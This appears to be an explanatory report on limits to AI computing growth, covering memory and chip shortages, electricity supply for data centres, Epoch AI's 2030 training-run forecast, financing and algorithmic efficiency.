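Companies began to ration computing power in 2026. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Both decisions are consistent with a shortage, but a company with spare chips may also close an unprofitable service or limit heavy users on a flat-rate plan.

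The technology analyst Benedict Evans considers the shortage temporary. He argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that it came mostly from one use, software development, and that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. He is probably right that the shortage will ease eventually, but those data centres need HBM, and most of the new memory factories open in 2028 or later. Some of the data centres also have to wait for electricity.

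Epoch's growth rate can be used to estimate roughly how long a shortage delays deliveries. If missing parts cut deliveries by a fifth, as Liu's figure for packaging suggested in 2023, full supply would have been 1.25 times as large. Deliveries double every nine months, so they grow by that much in about three months. A shortage that halved deliveries would cause a nine-month delay. The delay gets longer if the shortage also lowers the growth rate. For instance, if capacity grew 2.5-fold each year but would otherwise have tripled, the delay would reach about seven months after three years. The actual delay is unknown because nobody has measured how many more chips companies would have bought in 2025 and 2026. The leading AI companies probably lost less time than the industry as a whole, because they bought a growing share of what the factories made.

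## Electricity supply for AI data centres, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2025, the main manufacturers had sold enough AI chips to use about 30 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) at full power, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

To reach 30 GW, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's maximum power, and then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. In Epoch AI's breakdown for Nvidia's GB200 systems, the other parts of the server multiply the processors' power by 1.53. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply it by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. A GB200 processor draws up to about 1,200 watts, so the site needs

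1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,900 watts per chip,

and 1 GW can run about 340,000 chips. Cooling takes so much power partly because the chips sit close together. A cabinet of 72 of them uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

The total power used by AI data centres has grown mainly because companies install more chips. Epoch AI found that the power each chip draws had risen by only a few per cent a year, although the increase from Nvidia's 700-watt H100 to its GB200 was much larger.

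The chips could use 30 GW, but actual use was lower. Some chips were probably still in warehouses or unfinished buildings, and data centres seldom run everything at full power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI, a research institute funded by American power companies, put AI capacity in the United States at only 5 GW in August 2025. If half the chips were in the United States, Epoch AI's method would give 15 GW there in December 2025. Even if capacity was doubling every year, growth over those four months would explain only a small part of the difference.

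### How the forecasts reach several gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast together that the largest single training run will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, up from 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) in 2025. They combined three trends:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and the efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year. Training runs have also become 26 to 50% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days. Assuming runs lengthen by 40% a year, the power they need should grow by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) ≈ 2.1 a year, close to the measured 2.2.

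Many training runs now last over 100 days, and companies don't want to wait much longer for a new model, so EPRI and Epoch AI expect run length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year. At 15%, the power needed for a run grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Starting from 125 MW, five years of growth at that rate gives about 15 GW, compared with about 5 GW at a factor of 2.1. The difference comes from the assumption about how long companies will wait.

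Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may respond to the limit on duration by slowing the growth of compute instead. The forecast also does not cover whether anyone can supply the power.

Forecasts of AI power capacity in the United States vary less than the evidence behind them would suggest. EPRI forecasts more than 50 GW by 2030, while Anthropic expects the country to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Epoch AI's data-centre guide forecasts 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and notes that 30 GW is about 5% of average American generation but around 90% of Britain's.

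### Why power may be the binding constraint

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also blamed a lack of power for the slow construction of data centres, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*.

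One cause is the queue for grid connections. Before connecting a power plant or a very large customer, a grid operator must study how the new flows will affect every nearby line and whether the network needs upgrading. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months more recently. Projects can also fail after leaving the queue. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements have collapsed since 2020, largely because of problems with permits, supply delays and financing.

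That figure comes from Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. They forecast that American grids will add about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can rely on when demand peaks. They expect solar farms and batteries to each add over 20 GW a year of rated capacity, but much less of that will be available when power is scarce. All the solar farms in a region stop generating at sunset. Four-hour batteries can cover a four-hour shortage, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk is from longer shortages. They project that American grids will have no spare capacity by 2027.

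Equipment is also scarce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give waits of three to four years for gas turbines and for the transformers that raise a power plant's voltage, up from about 18 months in the past. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives two to four years for large transformers and approaching seven for turbines. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, gives five years or more for both. The estimates probably cover different models and makers, but even the shortest wait for turbines, three years, is longer than the time companies need to build a gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI (2025) estimates at two years or less.

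GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large gas turbines, ended 2025 with about 80 GW of orders and reservations. It planned to make about 20 GW a year, so filling them would take about four years. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expects the United States to add about 63 GW of gas capacity by 2030. One of its analysts doubted that faster growth in demand would raise that figure much, because manufacturers could not deliver turbines much sooner.

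Equipment makers are cautious about expanding for the same reason as memory makers. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then orders fell. Horton recalls that ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories in 2005 and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

Some communities don't want data centres at all, and more turbines would not help developers where building is banned. Horton reports that New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on those above 20 MW.

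Trade disruption could make the shortages worse. In 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, listed 220 kinds of electrical equipment for AI data centres and scored the vulnerability of the critical ones by how few suppliers they had, how much trade in them fluctuated and whether imports were falling. In its illustrative scenarios, which are not forecasts, disruptions to key generating equipment could leave the United States with 7 to 31% less available net capacity in 2030 than it would otherwise have. RAND generally found equipment for generating power more vulnerable than equipment for transmitting it, which suggests that turbines deserve at least as much attention as transformers.

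### Why the price of power hardly matters

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives Epoch AI's reasons for expecting supply to follow demand. American power generation has not grown for decades, but demand has not grown either, so the lack of growth is not evidence that the country cannot build more capacity. Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips that use it.

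A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, which cost about $0.7 billion at $80 per MWh. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates that the building costs about $10 billion per gigawatt and the chips about $20 billion. Epoch AI gives a similar total, $32 billion, for a site of about that size in Abilene, Texas. If the chips last four years and the building fifteen, the yearly costs per gigawatt are about $5 billion for chips, $0.7 billion for the building and $0.7 billion for electricity.

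| Item | Cost per year, 1 GW data centre |
|---|---|
| Chips | $5.0 billion |
| Building | $0.7 billion |
| Electricity at $80 per MWh | $0.7 billion |
| Electricity at $160 per MWh | $1.4 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 11%. A year's delay is much more expensive if the company already owns the chips, because it loses a quarter of their useful life, worth $5 billion. To avoid that loss, it could pay about $140 more per MWh for all four years and still break even. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes the same point about power plants. It estimates that they account for about 7% of a data centre's cost, so paying twice as much for one that starts sooner could easily be worthwhile.

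An AI company that offers double the price for a large turbine may only take another buyer's place in the queue. Higher prices increase total supply only if they pay for something that producers would not otherwise have made or used. The disagreement about power is therefore mostly about how quickly supply can grow. That depends on how easily other power sources for data centres can replace large turbines on the grid, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

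### Power plants beside the data centre

The most efficient gas plants use the heat from one turbine to make steam that drives a second. In some regions, these plants take four to six years to plan and build. AI companies often choose smaller machines that waste more fuel but arrive sooner. xAI got a 140 MW data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, using portable gas turbines.

Many types of machine can do this work. In October 2025, VoltaGrid agreed to supply Oracle with 2.3 GW from gas engines, which work much like a lorry's engine. ProEnergy sells 48 MW turbines built around the cores of old Boeing 747 engines. Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, sold the data-centre developer Crusoe 29 turbines based on the airliner's engine for about $1.25 billion. Their total capacity is 1.21 GW, so the price is about $1,030 per kilowatt. Boom had not yet delivered any. The utility American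 Electric Power agreed to pay about $2.65 billion for roughly 900 MW of fuel cells, or nearly $3,000 per kilowatt. On Asterisk's figures, the chips cost $20,000 per kilowatt, so even the fuel cells would add only about 15% to that.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect well over half of new American data centres to generate their power on site from 2028. They write that getting around the shortage of large turbines "proved far easier than many had feared", because new suppliers entered the market. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors, but the orders support its general direction.

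A site without a grid connection needs its own spare generators. Data centre operators traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Meeting that target with on-site generation would be extremely expensive. Meta now aims for 99% at many of its AI data centres, which allows up to 88 hours without power a year, so they can do without backup generators.

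On-site power does not remove the equipment shortage. RAND found that it needs many of the same parts as grid projects. Horton argues that solar panels and batteries can supply a 100 MW site quickly, but that any gigawatt-scale network needs custom-built high-voltage transformers, which take five years or more. That objection is probably weaker for gas engines beside the building, because electricity travelling a short distance does not need such a high voltage. Gas generators also pollute the air. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels near the Memphis site rose sharply after xAI installed its turbines.

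### Using the grid outside peak hours

American coal plants and efficient gas plants ran at only 50 to 55% of their capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global. The grid is short of power on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings but has plenty at most other times. A data centre that used less power during these shortages could draw on the spare capacity for the rest of the year.

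Researchers at Duke University estimated that cutting data centres' yearly consumption by 0.25% would allow 76 GW of new demand, according to Ostrovsky. The Council on Foreign Relations cites roughly 100 GW from the same work, for a cut of about 0.5%. A 0.25% cut is equivalent to switching everything off for 22 hours a year. Leaving the chips idle for that long would cost the 1 GW data centre only about $12.5 million.

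The site could also keep running on batteries. Supplying 1 GW for four hours takes 4 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of storage. BloombergNEF's figures for storage packs imply a 2026 price of about $86 per kWh, so the packs would cost about $340 million before installation, less than 2% of the price of the chips.

Flexible demand is far less common than its low cost would suggest. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. Stopping and restarting a large training run is awkward, and operators have promised customers a steady service. Duke's 76 GW figure also describes the country's power plants as a whole, while each data centre still needs a local line that can carry its power. The figure is best read as an upper estimate of the capacity that new rules and contracts could free up without new power plants.

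AI companies can also spread a training run over several sites. EPRI reports that developers have already synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, while a training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. A run split across sites could draw on several plants, but it would still need the same total amount of electricity.

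### Announced and completed projects

Pessimists and optimists also count different things. Horton cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that only a third of the 12 GW of American data-centre campuses planned for the year were under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, whose SemiAnalysis count tracks buildings one by one, expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026 and considered most reports of delays overblown. Bloomberg's report concerned large campuses, while the SemiAnalysis count covers data centres in general, including those begun years earlier.

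Planned dates are unreliable even for real projects. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it cannot get a transformer or circuit breaker. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would have over 9 GW by 2029. Most of that capacity could still arrive on time, but a forecaster who counts announced capacity as if it were already built will be too optimistic.

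Completed projects show fast growth so far. Electricity use by data centres surged in 2025 despite tightening bottlenecks, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The record power for a single AI site has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, roughly as fast as the power used by training runs grew in earlier years. A severe national power shortage should have slowed this growth, although companies may have used the best sites first.

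Idle chips or buildings would be the clearest evidence of a power shortage, but there are only scattered reports of them, and nobody has published a count of idle AI chips. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. The same month, Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, designed for 48 MW each, stood empty while the local utility upgraded its network. Together they would have used about 0.3% of Epoch AI's 30 GW.

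Power was probably the binding constraint for particular companies and places, while chips and memory limited the industry as a whole. Chip buyers' behaviour is indirect evidence for this. Under the minimum rule, a company that can't power its chips gains nothing by buying more, yet buyers competed fiercely for scarce memory throughout 2026. Some may have been stockpiling for sites that would open later, but if idle chips had been common, their owners would have had good reason to cancel orders. The industry-wide constraint could change once new memory factories open.

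Builders could also run out of workers before they run out of turbines. The 1.2 GW site in Abilene employed over 5,000 people, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's article. At the same ratio, building 100 GW would take about 417,000 workers if all the sites were under construction at once.

### A known technology with long lead times

Power companies already know how to build everything a data centre needs, and the United States added power plants quickly in the early 2000s. In 2026, extra money bought gas engines, fuel cells and rebuilt aircraft engines within months or a few years, even if it could not buy a large turbine for the next year. Battery makers before 1991, by contrast, did not know how to build a cell as light as Sony's, so even ten times the money would not have bought Edison a lithium-ion battery in 1901.

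Electricity supply will therefore probably delay AI data centres rather than limit them permanently. The delay could still be long, because transformer makers remember the collapse in orders after the last boom and may be reluctant to expand, and a moratorium has no natural end date.

### Calculations per joule

How much computing a gigawatt can support depends on how many calculations a chip performs per joule, the energy of one watt for one second. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per joule.

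According to Epoch AI, energy efficiency has improved by 40% a year among leading AI chips and by 26% a year in a wider set of chips, doubling about every two or three years. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that a separate Epoch AI study found an improvement of 34% a year for whole AI supercomputers. These rates far exceed the 4.3% a year for the energy density of lithium-ion cells, but compute has grown much faster, so power use has kept rising.

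Some of the gain comes from using shorter numbers. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and the H100 does twice as many 8-bit multiplications as 16-bit ones for the same power. Nvidia's newer chips also handle 4-bit numbers. These savings will soon run out, because designers can halve the length only twice more before reaching a single bit.

More efficient buildings would save even less electricity. Cooling and electrical losses raise a site's consumption to 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, so eliminating them would cut the total by 29%. Companies earlier saved a lot of electricity by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to modern data centres. But Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the major AI companies started in modern data centres, so they will have to find most of their savings in chips,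 scheduling and models.

Physics also limits how energy-efficient chips can be. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit that Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. Ordinary silicon chips can't come near Landauer's limit because each operation involves many bits, transistors need extra energy to switch reliably, and charging the wires between them also takes energy.

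In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum energy efficiency of conventional silicon chips by adding up the least energy that switching, wiring and leakage would require. Their central estimate was about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. This is uncertain because it depends on how far engineers can shrink and rearrange the wiring. A different kind of hardware could also have a higher limit, as lithium-ion cells did compared with lead-acid batteries.

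If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would rise 200-fold in about 16 years, or by around 2039. At 26% a year it would take 23 years. Progress would probably slow well before then, as it did with batteries and with the supply voltage of processors. If the compute for the largest training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, less than four years of growth would offset the 200-fold gain. More efficient chips can therefore delay the need for more power plants, but not for long. Horton calculates that if American AI capacity kept growing tenfold every five years, it would reach 500 GW by 2035 and use more electricity than all American customers buy today.

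## Forecasts of AI computing power to 2030

By 2024 the compute used to train the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI asked whether this could continue until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 in turn took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, released in 2019, which used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

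Epoch AI considered four possible limits: electric power, chips, training data and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays within a training run. It estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030 if nothing else stood in the way, then applied the minimum rule:

largest run = min(power limit, chip limit, data limit, latency limit).

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
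|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Each range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, so growth could stay on trend for the rest of the decade. It expected power to be the first factor to limit growth, followed by chips.

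### The power and chip limits

For power, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s with a power capacity of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. The run would then need

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW.

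Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could get. It projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it could use about 8 GW.

That much power would have to come from several sites, which must exchange results after every training step. With one 2024 network switch at each site, sharing a single update of a model with 16 trillion weights would take about five seconds, which would cap the training run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected companies to install many more switches and cables, since these cost little compared with the chips.

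The chip limit follows from another multiplication. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40% of that. In six months, or 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, 16 million H100s could therefore do

1.6 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

One company might own only a fifth of the world's AI chips, so the world would need the equivalent of 80 to 100 million H100s. Epoch AI's central projection of chip supply was well above that, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

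### The latency limit

Adding chips speeds up training only to a point, because a network's updates have to happen one after another. In each update, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, and change them all. They can't start the next update until this one is finished, because the next changes depend on the new weights.

Thousands of chips can share the work on one batch, but even an unlimited number would need some minimum time for each update. The data must pass through the network's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and backwards to trace the errors. Each layer takes four matrix multiplications in each direction, and the chips have to exchange results after every one. Epoch AI put the minimum at 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication and 9.2 for an exchange within one server. A layer therefore takes at least 8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds per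 update, and

shortest training time = time per layer × layers × (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch).

Suppose a layer takes 120 microseconds and a batch holds 60 million tokens, as GPT-4's reportedly did. A model with 700 trillion weights would have about 900 layers, so each update would take at least 0.11 seconds. Training it on 14 quadrillion tokens would take 233 million updates, or a little over nine months. Epoch AI did not expect companies to train for much longer than that, so this run, at about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, is close to the largest possible. Exchanges between servers are slower, and at 400 microseconds per layer the limit falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

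Larger batches would reduce the number of updates. Each update applies the average correction from all the examples in a batch, and more examples make that average more accurate. Beyond the critical batch size, extra examples hardly improve the average, so doubling the batch doubles the work for almost the same update. Larger models can probably use larger batches. Epoch AI assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of weights, an assumption it called speculative.

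Even the low end of the latency range is about 6,000 times the compute used in the largest known training run, so latency is unlikely to be what limits training runs this decade.

### The data limit

A larger model needs more training text. The usual rule, named after a DeepMind model called Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens for each weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so

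compute = 6 × weights × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training set of 2024. By this formula, that much text is enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little over a third of what the 2030 trend requires.

Images and video could make up the difference, but nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to. Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290 and used 22 as its central guess. Combined with other uncertainties, this gave an estimated total supply of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute rises with the square of the data, this 50-fold range in data becomes a 2,500-fold range in the compute of the largest possible training run.

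The estimate left out synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them, and train the next model on those that work. Epoch AI calculated that making data this way might roughly double the compute needed for a training run. It was reluctant to rely on the method because models trained too heavily on their own output can get worse, and because faulty tests can let bad solutions into the training data.

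Since then, reinforcement learning has made the data limit much less worrying. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. People still have to supply the problems and ways of checking the answers, but the model produces most of the text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that compute could keep growing this way even if human data grew much more slowly.

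This works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes little time. A company that wants a model to give better legal or business advice may wait months to learn whether the advice was good. Data could therefore still limit progress in some subjects after it stops limiting the size of training runs.

### How the forecast compares with late 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Fourfold growth from the 2024 record would have given only about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the model's release in July 2025, so growth was ahead of the forecast.

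The trend implies a training run of slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Outsiders can't check whether a run that large has taken place, because the leading companies no longer publish the figures needed to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. If Grok 4's training run were still the largest, training compute would have to grow slightly more than fourfold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

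Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30 to 100% and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's. At those rates, new computing capacity would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. It has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, despite shortages of chip packaging and memory.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. A company with a fifth of those chips could in principle carry out the training run that Epoch AI had forecast for 2030. However, it would have to use almost all of them for six months, leaving few for its customers.

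Epoch AI's 2024 power forecast looks too cautious. Epoch assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts predicted, which left 30 GW for AI in the United States in 2030. It now expects 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, mainly because data-centre builders found generators they could install quickly, whereas it had assumed that new power plants would take three to five years. It was too optimistic about transformers, allowing up to two years for delivery when large ones often took three or more by 2026.

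Individual sites have also grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing power at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in under two years. This growth rate is uncertain because it rests on ten record-holding data points with estimated sizes and dates. When Epoch AI varied these estimates at random, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

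The largest AI data center by computing power is currently Colossus 2 in Tennessee, built by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI projected that it would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 and that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expects growth to return to trend when Meta's Hyperion reaches the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s around January 2028. Hyperion would still be below the trend, however, since 3.3-fold growth from the start of the trend would give about 5 million by then.

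Under the 2024 study's assumptions about efficiency and duration, Colossus 2 could carry out a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months, almost 30 times Grok 4's. If the record reached 3.7 million in January 2028 and then grew 3.3-fold a year, a single site would be large enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by spring 2029, or by autumn if it grew 2.3-fold a year. Hardware on this scale would make the forecast run possible, but the owner might prefer to divide the site among several projects, and most large sites also serve customers.

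Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, somewhat above the 2024 forecast. The agreement between the two reports is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI produced both and extended much the same trends in each.

The 2025 report also contains a reason to expect slower growth. A leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it ran. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year but total capacity only 2.3-fold. Even if training compute grew only fourfold a year, one run would use about 40% of world capacity by 2030. If total capacity instead tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the share would be about 11%. Either way, training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips for long after 2030.

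### Money as a fifth limit

In its 2024 calculation, Epoch AI did not try to predict whether anyone would buy the $100 billion to $200 billion worth of chips needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Two years later, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic had paid for its expansion. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Investors have since provided or promised nearly that much in loans.

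About $34.5 billion of this is for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed loans and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Another $15.2 billion is for five data centres, and Google would cover part of the loss if the tenant stopped paying rent.

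Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The evidence is fairly strong, because much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and because some investors lent without Broadcom's guarantee. But Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the equipment debt, so the deal relied on Broadcom's credit as much as Anthropic's. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW through 2028 in the same way. At the same price per gigawatt and with the same share guaranteed, this would require about $600 billion of guarantees, a very large amount for one supplier even if customers repay some of the early loans in that time.

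The deal also shows how much a company's ability to pay for computing power depends on its revenue. If Anthropic's lease has to repay the whole $34.5 billion over five years at an average of 6% interest, the payments come to about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of the company's revenue when it announced the plan, but only about 17% of the $47 billion a year it was earning by May 2026.

Revenue has grown fast enough so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following three months. Spending on compute has also been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

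If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, a company that wants to quadruple its computing power every year has to roughly triple its annual spending each time. To keep pace with that spending, OpenAI's revenue would have to exceed $3 trillion a year by August 2030, about 5% of the total pay of the world's workers.

Paying for one run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is much easier. A $200 billion cluster, paid off over four years at 6% interest, costs about $58 billion a year. If OpenAI could spend a quarter of its revenue on the cluster, it would need annual revenue of about $230 billion, which it would reach by August 2030 if revenue grew 55% a year. That growth would still be extraordinary for such a large company, but it is far below OpenAI's recent rate.

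The whole industry faces a tighter limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, and was taking most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

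More of the money is now borrowed, which makes the expansion more vulnerable to a loss of confidence. BIS, the bank that serves the world's central banks, says technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from their own earnings but are turning to debt for AI. According to the University of Chicago's business school, most of the financing for AI's physical infrastructure is off the large technology companies' balance sheets, where investors struggle to track it. Outsiders could therefore be late to notice that lenders had become overextended.

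### Linked limits and missing ones

Treating limits as independent can make a forecast too pessimistic. Suppose that power, chips, data and latency each have an 80% chance of allowing a particular training run. The chance that all four allow it is 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent, but 80% if the same conditions determine all four.

In 2024, Epoch AI partly allowed for links between the limits on computing power. For example, it assumed that fast growth in chip production would tend to coincide with fast growth in power for data centres, because a company that buys more chips also pays for more electricity. It also assumed that companies would train for longer if either was scarce. But it relied on judgement to set the strength of these links, and it omitted the most important one by leaving out investment. If lenders lost confidence, orders for chips, power plants and buildings would fall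 together. A study could then be right about every physical limit and still greatly overestimate the computing power available in 2030.

A forecaster can also miss a limit that a new method creates. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage of data, but it requires the model to write practice answers one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes almost 17 minutes. If every update had to wait for such an answer, a nine-month run would have time for only about 23,000 updates, compared with more than 200 million in the latency calculation. Companies can start new answers before the slowest ones finish, so the real effect is smaller, but the 2024 estimate did not include this delay.

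Safety pauses and regulation can also slow training when chips, power and money are all available.

Epoch AI foresaw part of the memory shortage. In 2024 it named HBM and packaging as the main constraints on chip production, and reported that HBM was nearly sold out until 2026. It also noted that manufacturers were getting much of their extra HBM by converting production lines for ordinary memory. But it did not predict the effect on phone and computer makers or the jump in memory prices. Its model assumed that scarce memory would limit only how many chips manufacturers could make, but in 2026 the shortage also reduced how many chips a given budget could buy.

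## Whether better software can make up for scarce computing power

Phone and laptop makers got around slow progress in batteries mainly by cutting the energy each task used. AI developers can cut the computing a model needs in much the same way, so a chip shortage need not slow AI progress proportionally. Like phone makers, they have used most of these efficiency gains to do more, so their demand for chips has kept rising.

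### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If matching last year's result takes a third as much compute this year, efficiency has tripled, and a developer with the same chips can train as if it had three times as many.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the yearly gain from better software, which range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, with a 95% range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. For the whole training process, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, found only 1.5-fold for small models and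 2.5-fold for the largest.

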